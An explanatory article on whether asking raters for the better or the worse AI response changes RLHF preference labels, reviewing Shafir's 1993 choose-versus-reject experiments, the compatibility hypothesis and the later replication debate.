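# Choosing versus rejecting: does asking for the better or the worse response give the same preference labels?

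## When are "which is better" and "which is worse" the same question?

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two options and picks one. Developers of AI chatbots use these comparisons to teach a language model, the program that writes a chatbot's text, which answers people want. The rater reads a prompt (a user's question or request) and two responses, then picks the better response. A preference label records which response won and which lost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. They then train the chatbot towards responses that score well. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that comparisons are appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier for both people and models than writing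 a good one.

Raters in this scheme could be asked which response is worse instead of which is better, and the developer could record the other response as the winner. The two questions might not produce the same labels. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, the psychologist Shafir (1993) reported that people choose some options more often than the alternative when asked which to choose, and also reject those same options more often when asked which to reject. If raters of AI responses do the same, a preference label depends partly on which question the rater was asked.

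### How a pick becomes a label

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored details about their users, raters saw responses A and B side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a set of over 40,000 human-labelled comparisons. Its raters could mark either response as slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but they could not choose a tie. Apart from the tie and the "neither" option, every answer in both projects used the word "better", and neither project asked raters for the worse response.

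Much of this grading is then lost. Anthropic's early work on its Claude chatbot used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers, like others, reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

Datasets usually label the losing response "rejected", which overstates what happened. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts to compare long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts looked at each pair, and each picked the report they preferred overall, without rejecting the other. A majority vote then determined which report was labeled preferred and which rejected. Human reviewers and a language model had already screened the candidates and kept only the two best reports for each question, so even the "rejected" reports had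 been judged better than the other candidates.

Lambert similarly notes that the "chosen" response beat the alternative shown but may still be wrong. Some projects let raters flag such cases. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a fourth label, besides A, B and tie, for pairs in which both responses were bad or the rater could not judge. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair that at least one rater marked as having no valid response. A thumbs-down button on a chatbot comes closer to real rejection, since the user rejects a single response without seeing an alternative.

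### Procedure invariance and complementarity

If raters simply reported settled preferences, asking which response is worse would give the same preference labels as asking which is better. Decision theorists call this assumption procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking for a person's preference should give the same answer. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review, Slovic pairs it with description invariance, the assumption that equivalent descriptions of the options should also give the same answer. Both assumptions are needed to represent a person's preferences as maximizing a single quantity called utility, which is much like a reward model's score.

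People do violate procedure invariance, sometimes by a wide margin. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safe bet had an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The risky bet had a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. The gamblers split about evenly when choosing between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the risky one. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, and he warns against treating the choice as the true preference and the price as the distortion. Likewise, if "better" and "worse" give different preference labels, that alone does not show that "worse" is the faulty question.

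Choosing and rejecting seem much more alike than choosing and pricing. When someone must pick between exactly two options, rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. This property is called complementarity. If procedure invariance holds, the percentage of people who choose an option when asked to choose and the percentage who reject it when asked to reject should add up to 100.

In an invented example, a user asks how to get limescale off a shower head. One response is a full page covering the tools, the soaking time, a trick for blocked nozzles and a schedule for preventing the problem, but it recommends adding bleach to the vinegar, a mixture that gives off toxic chlorine gas. The other is one correct sentence telling the user to soak the head in white vinegar for an hour, then rinse. Of 200 raters who see this pair, a random half answer "which response is better?" (the choose frame)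 and the other half answer "which response is worse?" (the reject frame). Suppose they answer as follows.

| Response | Picked as better | Picked as worse | Kept share | Complementarity sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, flawed | 60% | 55% | 45% | 115% |
| Short, thin | 40% | 45% | 55% | 85% |

The kept share is the share of raters in the reject frame who did not reject a response. The complementarity sum adds the share choosing it to the share rejecting it. Write E for the long response and O for the short one. In the reject frame everyone who does not reject E rejects O, and under complementarity the share rejecting O equals the share choosing E. It follows that

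P(choose E) + P(reject E) = 1,

or, equivalently, that P(choose E) equals the kept share of E. These are one test in two notations, because the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% is exactly the gap between the chosen share and the kept share. Here both come to 15 points. The sums for the two responses always add up to 200%, so an excess for one is a shortfall for the other.

In this example the mismatch reverses the majority label. The long response wins 60 to 40 when raters pick the better response and loses 55 to 45 when they pick the worse one. A mismatch doesn't always reverse the label. If 80% of raters had chosen the long response and 30% had rejected it, the two shares would sum to 110%, but the long response would have won both ways, by 80 to 20 and by 70 to 30. The label reverses only when the share of raters who choose a response as better and the share who don't reject it as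 worse fall on opposite sides of 50%.

Majority voting can widen the gap. If three raters vote on the shower-head pair, the long response wins about 65% of the time when they are asked which response is better, and about 43% of the time when they are asked which is worse. That is a gap of 22 points between majority labels, up from 15 points between individual raters.

*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021), which repeated Shafir's experiments with 1,026 people, describes the design as pairing an enriched option, which has more positive and more negative features, with an impoverished option, whose features are neutral. Here the long response is enriched, because it is both more useful and more dangerous, and the short response is impoverished, because it has little to praise or object to. The match is only approximate, since a correct answer is arguably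 a good feature in itself, and a chlorine warning may matter more than any feature of the holiday resorts in such experiments. Still, a rater who looks for merits and a rater who looks for faults could judge this pair differently.

### What the sum cannot show

Chandrashekar and colleagues, like Shafir, randomly assigned each person to either the choosing or the rejecting question, so the test compares groups and cannot identify which individuals are inconsistent. Random assignment does allow an inference about what would have happened if everyone had answered both questions. With 60% choosing the long response and 55% rejecting it, at least 15% of people would have done both. The actual share could be much higher, because the same percentages would result if 55% of people chose and rejected the long response, 40% chose and rejected the short one, and only 5% answered consistently.

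Choice and rejection rates that sum to 100% don't prove that raters are consistent. Raters who flip a coin in both frames choose each response 50% of the time and reject it 50% of the time, which also sums to 100%. If 60% of raters choose the long response and 40% reject it, up to 80% could still contradict themselves, as long as half of those choose and reject the long response and the other half choose and reject the other one.

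Carelessness that differs between the frames is more of a problem, because it can make the frames disagree for reasons unrelated to the responses' merits and faults. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer a response. If everyone pays attention in the choose frame but half the raters guess in the reject frame, 80% will choose the response and 35% will reject it, instead of 20%. The two shares then add up to 115%. A sum above 100% shows that the frames gave different answers, but finding out why takes further evidence.

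One remedy is to put both questions to the same people, but raters disagree with themselves even when the question stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters judged pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where the first answer had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". Ten people is a small sample, but some raters will seem to contradict themselves when the question changes only because their answers vary from one occasion to the next. An experimenter needs to repeat the identical question to learn how much variation to expect.

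With 100 raters in each frame, the 15-point gap in the shower-head example is only about twice its standard error, so chance could fairly easily produce a gap near that size. Ordinary preference data has far fewer raters per pair (three to five, for Wang and colleagues), too few to test each pair separately. An analyst has to pool many pairs and decide in advance which response in each pair counts as enriched. Averaging over both responses is useless because the two responses' sums always average 100%, whatever the raters do.

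The 100% benchmark also assumes that raters must pick a response. If they can call a tie, perfectly consistent raters will produce a sum of 100% minus the share of ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retained 821 judgments, of which 148 (18%) were ties, so the benchmark for that interface would be about 82%, provided that raters call ties equally often in both frames. A "both bad" option lowers the benchmark in the same way, but raters may use it more often when asked for the worse response.

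### Two ways to change the question

A comparison question has a polarity, which is whether it asks for the better or the worse response, and a criterion, which is the quality the rater judges, such as helpfulness or harmfulness. Changing "which is better?" to "which is worse?" reverses the polarity and keeps the criterion. A developer can change either one, but complementarity applies only to changes in polarity.

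Changes of criterion are common in current practice. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), raters saw a real answer from an online discussion platform beside one written by AI. On the same page, they were asked which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which they would prefer to like or endorse. Both questions ask for the answer with more of some quality, so the polarity is constant, and a rater can pick a different answer for each question without being inconsistent. *PADMÉ* (2026), which collected comparisons of conversations conducted by AI agents, told raters to judge one named criterion and ignore everything else, even if the conversation that won on that criterion had failed at its task.

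"Better" is vaguer, and projects define it differently. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* put correctness first and used length or fluency only to break ties. Under that rule, the short shower-head response would almost certainly win. Wang and colleagues had raters put overall helpfulness first and then correctness, and weigh the impact of mistakes instead of counting them, so a response that names the right winner of a football tournament but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names the wrong winner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked which answer the person would prefer to receive. Such instructions can settle a pair like the shower-head one whether raters are asked for the better or the worse response. They also complicate any experiment that compares the two questions, since raters who have detailed rules for "better" and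 none for "worse" may apply different criteria to each.

A rater might find the long response more useful overall, even with the bleach, and also recognise that it is more dangerous. That rater would answer four questions about the pair with these labels.

| Question | Response picked | Winner in the label |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | Long | Long |
| Which is less helpful? | Short | Long |
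| Which is more harmful? | Long | Short |
| Which is less harmful? | Short | Short |

This rater is consistent. Reversing the polarity changes which response the rater picks but not which one wins, while switching from helpfulness to harmfulness changes the winner. Another rater might think that advice that could gas the user isn't helpful at all, in which case the short response would win on all four questions. Asking one group for the "more helpful" response and another for the "less harmful" response changes both polarity and criterion. If the two groups' results don't match, the experimenter can't tell which change caused the mismatch without also asking raters the other two questions.

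## What did Shafir's 1993 experiments find?

Shafir varied whether a question asked people to choose or to reject, and tried to hold everything else constant. He wrote eight short decision problems, seven with two options and one with three, and each problem contained one enriched option. About half of the people who saw each problem answered the choose question, and the rest answered the reject question.

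According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, who compared the original procedure with their own, Shafir gave the problems on paper to paid undergraduates at an American university. Each student saw two or three of the problems, with filler items in between, and between 139 and 424 students answered each problem. Shafir varied which option came first, so a habit of picking the first one could not favour the enriched option. All the decisions were hypothetical.

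### The custody problem

In the first problem, students imagined serving on the jury in a sole-custody case over an only child after a messy divorce. The economic, social and emotional facts were ambiguous, so the students had to decide from a few observations about each parent. Chen's (2015) dissertation on this type of problem, *Selection Versus Rejection*, reprints the two descriptions, which are matched feature by feature below.

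| | Parent A (impoverished) | Parent B (enriched) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Average | Above average |
| Bond with the child | Reasonable rapport | Very close |
| Social life | Relatively stable | Extremely active |
| Work | Average hours | Lots of travel |
| Health | Average | Minor problems |

A juror could cite Parent B's income and closeness to the child as reasons in the parent's favour, and the travel and health problems as reasons against. The extremely active social life could count either way.

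One group of students decided which parent should be awarded sole custody, and the other group decided which parent should be denied it. Of those awarding custody, 64% picked Parent B. Of those denying it, 55% also picked Parent B, so only 45% left the child with Parent B. A majority vote would therefore award Parent B custody under one question and deny it under the other. Consistent answers would make the 64% and 55% shares sum to 100%, but they sum to 119%. If every student had answered both questions with the same results, at least 19% would have contradicted themselves.

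### The other seven problems

*Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility* reprints the scenarios as Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues used them in their replication. Students compared an average holiday spot with one that had gorgeous beaches, coral reefs and an ultra-modern hotel, but also very cold water, strong winds and no nightlife. They compared an average course with a fascinating but demanding one, and a good ice cream with an excellent one that was high in cholesterol. The table shows how the wording of the "reject" question varied with the kind of decision. Its percentages are for the enriched option.

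| Problem | Choose / reject question | Students | Chosen | Rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday spot | Prefer / cancel | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115% |
| Course | Take now / postpone | 424 | 75% | 35% | 110% |
| Lotteries, first pair | Choose / give up | 279 | 75% | 50% | 125% |
| Lotteries, second pair | Choose / give up | 278 | 77% | 40% | 117% |
| Ice cream | Choose / give up | 359 | 72% | 45% | 117% |
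| Council candidates | Vote for / not vote for | 398 | 21% | 92% | 113% |
| Three lotteries | Choose one / reject two | 139 | 61% | 56% | 117% |

All eight sums, including the one for custody, exceed 100%. Some of the individual results are weak, such as the 15-point excess in the holiday problem, which is about twice its standard error. But if each sum were equally likely to fall above or below 100%, the chance of all eight exceeding it would be 1 in 256, assuming that the problems are independent and that Shafir reported every one he ran.

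In all eight problems, more students took the enriched option when asked to choose than kept it when asked to reject. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, wrote that people most often chose the enriched option and also most often rejected it. That is true of the custody problem but overstates the other results. In the holiday, course, ice cream and second lottery problems, most students kept the enriched option under both questions, and in the first lottery problem, exactly half gave it up. If these answers had been preference labels, only the custody problem, among the seven with two options, would clearly have produced opposite majority labels.

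The candidate problem shows that an enriched option can gain from the choosing question even when it is unpopular. Students were voting for the president of their town council. Candidate A was a local businessman who enjoyed camping, had two children at the local school and had majored in history. Candidate B, the enriched option, had served honourably as the council's vice president and had organised a fund-raiser for the children's hospital, but had also bragged about his promiscuity and refused to disclose his tax records. Only 21% voted for Candidate B when asked to choose. When asked to reject a candidate, 92% rejected him, so 8% kept him. He lost under both questions, but his share was more than twice as large when students were choosing.

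This problem also helps rule out the possibility that students in the reject frame were confused and guessed. Guessing could explain the first lottery pair. One lottery offered a 50% chance of winning $50, worth $25 on average. The enriched one offered an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10, worth $118 on average. A possible $10 loss seems a weak reason to reject the better lottery, and the 50% who rejected it is exactly the share that coin-flipping would produce. But guessing pulls every percentage towards 50%, so it would have lowered Candidate B's rejection rate. If 79% of attentive students rejected him and half of the reject group guessed, about 65% would have rejected him, and the sum of his choice and rejection rates would have been about 86%, rather than the actual 113%.

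### Three options and two rejections

The last problem had three lotteries, so students in the reject frame turned down two, one at a time, and were left with the third. The enriched lottery offered an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $20. The other two offered a 50% or 60% chance of a much smaller prize, with no risk of a loss.

In the choose frame, 61% took the enriched lottery. In the reject frame, 56% rejected it at one of the two steps, so only 44% ended up with it. If the frame made no difference, the choosing and rejecting rates would still sum to 100%, because the share of people who choose a lottery would equal the share left with it after two rejections. Someone picking at random would choose a given lottery one time in three and reject it two times in three.

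A majority of students rejected the enriched lottery, but it was not the most rejected of the three. Each student rejected two lotteries, so every 100 students made 200 rejections. The enriched lottery received 56 of these, and the other two received an average of 72 each.

### How large the effect was

Chandrashekar and colleagues later calculated effect sizes for the eight problems using Cohen's d, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They tested whether the enriched option received more than half of all picks, counting choices and rejections together. Pooled over the eight problems, this gave d = 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.40). They also compared the share who chose the enriched option with the share who kept it, which gave d = 0.38 (0.29 to 0.46).

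For two options, both calculations measure the same excess over 100%, but they estimate chance variation differently. Comparing the chosen and kept shares accounts for the smaller variation in percentages when nearly everyone agrees, so it gives a larger d on problems where that happens. For the candidates, the two calculations give d values of 0.23 and 0.38.

In the custody problem, for example, the enriched parent received 59.5% of all picks, about 2.5 standard errors above half. Dividing 2.5 by the square root of 170, the number of students, gives a correlation r of 0.19, which the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts to a d of 0.39. So when opinion is fairly evenly split, a d of about 0.4 corresponds to a gap of about 19 percentage points between the chosen share and the kept share.

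### The compatibility hypothesis

Shafir explained his results with the principle that people give more weight to information that matches the kind of answer they have to give. Psychologists had already applied this principle to other judgments. Chen describes an earlier experiment in which Slovic, Griffin and Tversky showed people companies' market values and their rankings by market value from a previous year. People predicting next year's value relied more on the value, and people predicting next year's rank relied more on the rank.

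Shafir's compatibility hypothesis is that good features weigh more in choosing than in rejecting, and bad features weigh more in rejecting than in choosing. Shafir proposed that this happens because people look for reasons to take an option when choosing, and for reasons to turn one down when rejecting.

One way to write this is to give each option a score:

score = (g × good features) − (b × bad features)

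Here g and b are the weights a person puts on good and bad features. Under either question, the person keeps the option with the higher score. The hypothesis is that g is larger in the choose frame and b is larger in the reject frame.

Suppose that g is 3 and b is 2 when jurors award custody, and that g is 2 and b is 3 when they deny it. Parent A's features are all middling, so let Parent A score zero under both questions. Parent B then wins whenever Parent B's score is above zero. Jurors may disagree about how good and how bad Parent B's features are, so imagine 100 jurors who fall into three groups.

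| Jurors | Good features of B | Bad features of B | B's score when awarding | B's score when denying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 impressed | 4 | 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| 19 torn | 4 | 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| 36 worried | 2 | 4 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 4 − 12 = −8 |

When asked which parent should get custody, the impressed and torn jurors pick Parent B, 64% in total. When asked which parent should be denied custody, the torn and worried jurors pick Parent B, 55% in total. Those two percentages are Shafir's results. The example's other numbers are invented to fit them, and many other sets would fit equally well. In this example, the 19 points above 100% come from the torn jurors, who see enough reasons on both sides that the question decides their answer.

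The sum can exceed 100% only if the weights change with the question. If jurors used weights of 3 and 2 under both questions, the torn jurors would always favour Parent B, 36% would deny Parent B custody, and the sum would be 100%. The sum would also be 100% if jurors cared far more about bad features than good ones, as long as they did so under both questions.

The formula also explains why Shafir paired enriched options with impoverished ones. If two parents had equally bad features and one had better good features, that parent would score higher under any weights. The weights can affect which option scores higher only when one is better in some ways and worse in others.

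The hypothesis doesn't specify how far the weights move, so it can't predict whether a sum will be 119% or 105%. It does predict that an enriched option will have a sum above 100%, whether or not people find the option attractive. A sum reliably below 100% would count against the hypothesis, and later replications found some. The rival accentuation hypothesis, which *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* defends, instead predicts that the direction depends on which option is more attractive overall.

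### Why this troubles rational choice theory

The results violate procedure invariance, so they conflict with the standard economic theory that each option has one fixed value to a person. Under that theory, a juror who would award custody to Parent B would deny it to Parent A if asked which parent to reject.

Allowing for some randomness doesn't fix the theory, because the percentages still sum to 100% if jurors' opinions vary in the same way under both questions. The weighted score in the formula above can fit the results only if its weights depend on the question, and then Parent B no longer has a single value.

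Shafir argues more broadly that people have no reliable way to recognise two versions of a decision as the same. He contrasts this with language, where people readily understand that an active sentence and its passive form describe the same event, and with vision, where a blackboard seen from an angle still looks rectangular. With decisions, people build a preference from the version in front of them. He concludes that inconsistent preferences come from the basic way people process information and are not just avoidable mistakes.

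A defender of the standard theory could reply that some of Shafir's paired questions were not equivalent. "Cancel" and "give up" suggest that the student already has the holiday or the lottery, and Shafir notes that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Postponing a course also isn't quite rejecting it, since the student would still have to take it later. These differences might shift answers without any change in how students weigh good and bad features. The objection is weaker for the custody and candidate problems, because denying a parent custody or not voting for a candidate doesn't suggest that the student already has anything. The enriched options in those problems still had sums of 119% and 113%.

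## Has the finding replicated?

Nobody published a direct replication of Shafir's 1993 experiments until 2018. Two teams have now rerun them with the original wording, and most of the effects did not reappear. Shafir argues that the wording has become dated, and he and a colleague found the effect again with a rewritten version of the custody problem.

### The custody problem with 7,901 people

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings in laboratories around the world to learn how much results depend on who takes part and where. The team preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and reviewers approved the procedures in advance. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and the team tested each finding in about half of the samples. Of the problems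 in Shafir's paper, the team used only the custody problem.

Among the 7,901 people who answered the custody question, those in the choose frame awarded custody to Parent B, the enriched parent, 45.5% of the time, and those in the reject frame denied Parent B custody 47.6% of the time. The two shares add up to 93%, compared with 119% in Shafir's 1993 study. The effect was small and in the opposite direction to Shafir's (d = −0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.09). It was still enough to reverse the majority preference between frames, because most people in the choose frame awarded custody to Parent A, the average parent, and most people in the reject frame denied it to Parent A.

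About 19% of the individual samples showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction to Shafir's, 79% showed no significant effect and 2% showed a significant effect in his direction. Those percentages match 11, 46 and 1 of the 58 samples, which averaged about 136 people each. If the effect were as large as in 1993, a sample of that size would detect it about 60% of the time, so roughly 35 of the 58 should have shown a significant effect in his direction. The evidence for a reversed effect is weaker than the evidence against the original one, since the median sample had a d of only −0.04.

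Shafir replied in a commentary the same year. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, he objected that Klein and colleagues had tested one problem out of eight and had not varied which parent came first, and that social change since 1993 might have altered what the descriptions mean to people.

The order of the parents could explain the reversed effect. If Parent A always came first and 7% of people picked the first parent whatever the question, while everyone else answered consistently, Parent B's shares would add up to 93%, the total that Klein and colleagues found. But order is a poor explanation for the missing 1993 effect, because about 22% of people would have had to pick the first parent automatically to turn an underlying 119% into 93%.

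### All eight problems, with the original wording

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their replication before they knew about *Many Labs 2*, but their design meets two of Shafir's three objections. They used all eight problems and varied the order of the options. They recruited 1,026 people, with an average age of 39, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. This was slightly below their preregistered target of 1,092, which would have given them a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect in the original paper.

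The team kept Shafir's wording but changed his procedure. Participants answered online instead of on paper. Each person answered all eight problems in the same frame, either choose or reject, with no filler items. The team also had participants rate their attitudes to making choices before the problems and, after each problem, rate how good or bad each option was.

The table gives the results for the enriched option. A negative d means that more people kept the option than chose it.

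| Problem | Chosen | Rejected | Sum | Sum in 1993 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% | 119% | 0.03 |
| Holiday spot | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8% | 115% | −0.09 |
| Course | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1% | 110% | −0.10 |
| Lotteries, first pair | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0% | 125% | 0.30 |
| Lotteries, second pair | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6% | 117% | 0.45 |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3% | 117% | 0.07 |
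| Council candidates | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2% | 113% | −0.52 |
| Three lotteries | 68.1% | 21.8% | 89.9% | 117% | −0.22 |

Chandrashekar and colleagues found an effect like Shafir's in two of the eight problems, both with a pair of lotteries. They found the opposite effect in two others, the council candidates and the three lotteries, and no clear effect in the remaining four. The average d across all eight was −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.38 in the original.

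The four null results are informative because the sample was large. With about 513 people in each frame, each sum has a margin of error of roughly six points. The custody sum could plausibly be between 96% and 108%, but not the 119% Shafir found. The team also calculated that the custody answers were 7.7 times as likely if people picked the enriched parent exactly half the time overall as if they picked that parent more than half the time, which is what Shafir's hypothesis predicts.

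The three-lottery result needs a correction. Each person in the reject frame turned down two of the three lotteries, so the percentages of people who rejected each one should add up to 200%. The published percentages (41.3%, 36.9% and 21.8%) add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all rejections. The published test statistics are also correct only if each person's two rejections count as separate answers. Nobody could reject the same lottery twice, so the percentage of people who rejected the enriched lottery is double its 21.8% share of rejections, or 43.6%. Adding the 68.1% who chose it gives about 112%, which is nearly four standard errors above 100% and in the same direction as Shafir's result.

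With that correction, three problems show Shafir's effect, one shows the opposite and four show neither. The overall d rises only to about 0.05, so the 1993 finding still doesn't replicate as a whole. But the pattern is clearer, because all three lottery problems now show the effect and none of the five problems described in words does. The meaning of dollar amounts and odds has probably changed least since 1993, which fits Shafir's view that the other descriptions have become dated. But the enriched lotteries were also by far the most popular enriched options, and the accentuation hypothesis predicts a sum above 100% for popular options.

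In all seven two-option problems, the option that most people chose was also the option that most people kept when asked to reject, so both questions would have produced the same majority label.

The ratings that people gave after each problem hardly depended on whether they had been asked to choose or reject. The enriched option's rating differed between the two groups by a d of 0.00 to 0.09, even though the picks in the lottery problems differed by 0.30 and 0.45.

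The change of procedure may have removed the effect, since someone who rejects eight options in a row may settle into a routine that Shafir's students, who saw two or three problems among fillers, did not. Chandrashekar and colleagues think this unlikely. They argue that their results followed the pattern the accentuation hypothesis predicts, rather than being noise, and excluding inattentive participants made no difference. *Many Labs 2* is also some evidence against this explanation, since its participants answered only one of Shafir's problems and still showed no excess for the enriched parent.

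### Did the descriptions age?

Neither replication addressed Shafir's remaining objection, that the descriptions might no longer mean what they meant in 1993. Shafir and Cheek (2024) addressed it with new data in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*.

Shafir and Cheek begin with an analogy from a 1999 experiment by Downs and Shafir, who asked Americans which of two public figures better fitted various adjectives. Ronald Reagan was much better known to them than John Major, the recent British prime minister. Reagan was picked by 61% for "confident" and by 71% for "insecure", a sum of 132%. The explanation was that people can think of more examples of any trait in someone familiar. If the study were repeated decades later with the same names, one would expect the effect to fade as the names became less familiar, and that failure to replicate would not be evidence against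 the explanation. Shafir and Cheek argue that the custody problem is a similar case.

To measure how people now see the parents, they ran two preregistered surveys of Mechanical Turk workers, with 172 and 164 people after exclusions. Participants imagined a custody case and rated how good or bad it was for a parent to have each feature, from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). The table gives the average ratings of the original features in the first survey.

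| Parent A (impoverished) | Rating | Parent B (enriched) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 1.2 | Above-average income | 2.8 |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | 2.4 | Very close relationship with the child | 4.2 |
| Relatively stable social life | 2.6 | Extremely active social life | −0.4 |
| Average working hours | 2.0 | Lots of work-related travel | −1.9 |
| Average health | 1.7 | Minor health problems | −0.2 |

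According to Shafir and Cheek, people in pilot tests for the original study saw Parent A's features as neutral and Parent B's travel and health problems as clear drawbacks. By 2022, people rated everything about Parent A as good and were indifferent to the health problems. People saw work travel as neutral in ratings that Shafir and Cheek collected in late 2017, but as negative again in 2022, perhaps because the pandemic had made remote work normal.

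The weak point is that the 1993 ratings no longer exist, so nobody can check how far opinion has moved since then. People may always have seen average health as a good thing in a parent when they judged that feature by itself. The 2022 ratings are also an imperfect guide to what the *Many Labs 2* participants thought, because those participants answered years earlier and opinion about travel shifted in between.

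### The rewritten custody problem

Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions from features that people had rated. In the first, they kept every feature of Parent A close to neutral, each with an average rating within 0.55 of zero. Parent A isn't great at telling jokes, needs to travel occasionally, has minor bouts of insomnia, has mild dietary restrictions and did not finish college. Parent B has a fairly close relationship with the child, an above-average income and light working hours, but has a couple of drinks almost every night and is not very strict about household rules.

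The second version changed only Parent A's description from the original. Parent A still has average income and average health, but the other three features are now occasional travel, not being very strict about household rules and sometimes going out for a drink or two with friends.

Shafir and Cheek preregistered both studies and recruited 600 people for each on Prolific, another website for paid participants. They excluded people who failed an attention check or did not confirm that they had avoided answering at random. The table shows their results beside those of the two replications.

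| Study | People | Awarded to Parent B | Denied to Parent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, original wording | 7,901 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, original wording | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 102% |
| Shafir and Cheek, both parents rewritten | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Shafir and Cheek, only Parent A rewritten | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

Both new sums are above 100%, by 6.6 and 4.4 standard errors (d ≈ 0.59 and 0.38). In each study, most people asked which parent should be awarded custody chose Parent B, and so did most people asked which parent should be denied it. One of the majorities for denying custody was only 52% of 283 people, which is too close to half to be sure it is a majority.

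The compatibility hypothesis can be checked against these ratings. Suppose people give good features a weight of 3 and bad features a weight of 2 when choosing, and the reverse when rejecting. Each good point then adds one more to an option's score when choosing than when rejecting, and each bad point subtracts one less, so the score rises by the total of the option's good and bad points, ignoring minus signs. The choose frame therefore helps Parent B relative to Parent A only if Parent B's total is higher.

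The next table gives Parent B's lead on that total for each version of the problem, using the later rating where people rated a feature twice. It also gives Parent B's lead in overall attractiveness, which is good points minus bad points.

| Version | Parent B's lead, good plus bad | Parent B's lead, good minus bad | Sum for Parent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −0.3 | −4.9 | 93% and 102% |
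| Only Parent A rewritten | 5.6 | 2.5 | 119% |
| Both parents rewritten | 10.5 | 5.0 | 128% |

With the original wording, Parent B's total is no higher than the other parent's, so today the compatibility hypothesis predicts a sum of about 100%. This is good support for Shafir and Cheek's claim that the old custody problem no longer tests the hypothesis. The totals also rank the two new versions in the right order, but overall attractiveness ranks the versions in the same order, as the accentuation hypothesis predicts. Rewriting the problem gave Parent B more reasons for and against and also made Parent B the better parent overall, so the new results fit either hypothesis. The totals are also rough, because a feature with an average near zero, such as an extremely active social life, may be one that some people like and others dislike.

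Ageing is a less plausible explanation for the council candidates' results. Between 1993 and the replication, the share who voted for the enriched candidate fell from 21% to 9%, while the share who kept him when asked to reject someone rose from 8% to 29%. If people had simply changed their minds about his bragging or his tax records, both figures should have moved in the same direction. In the replication, the shares who voted for him and who rejected him sum to 80%, which the compatibility hypothesis could explain only if his nondescript rival now had more good and bad points in total than he did.

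### The replicators' reply

Shafir and Cheek had criticised replicators for concluding that an old finding "does not replicate" when they can conclude only that the old materials no longer give the old results. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) replied for the replication team in *On the process and value of direct close replications*. They point out that their paper had reported no *consistent* support, with two of the eight problems replicating, and had said that its results did not rule out the compatibility hypothesis. They still regard the replication of the 1993 paper as a failure overall.

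Shafir and Cheek had also objected to the label "very close replication". The team applied the label correctly according to a published checklist that compares a replication's materials, procedure and setting with the original's. The checklist doesn't cover whether the materials still have the properties that the theory needs. Shafir and Cheek are right that this matters, but their objection applies more to the checklist than to the replication.

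The strongest point in Chandrashekar and Feldman's rejoinder is that the 1993 paper reported no ratings, so there is no baseline for judging whether the ratings have changed. The paper's only similar check was that at least 85% of a separate group of 26 people identified the enriched option as having more reasons both for and against it. A replicator following the published method would have had no reason to survey people about each feature beforehand, because Shafir first described that step after the replications had failed.

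Chandrashekar and Feldman also find gaps in the new procedure. In their commentary, Shafir and Cheek demonstrated it on one of the eight problems and didn't explain why a rating within 0.55 of zero counts as neutral. They preregistered the studies but not the rule for picking features, so readers can't tell whether they set the rule before or after choosing the features, or how to apply it to a holiday or an ice cream. Shafir and Cheek report that another of their papers includes a revised version of the holiday problem, but that would be further evidence from the same researchers.

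Shafir and Cheek mention in passing that they ran the original custody problem in an unpublished 2021 study and failed to get the 1993 result. The rejoinder asks them to publish everything they have run, successes and failures, and asks why they would rerun the original wording if doing so teaches researchers so little. The failure does support one part of Shafir and Cheek's case. The original wording also failed when its own author ran the study, so incompetent replicators are not the problem.

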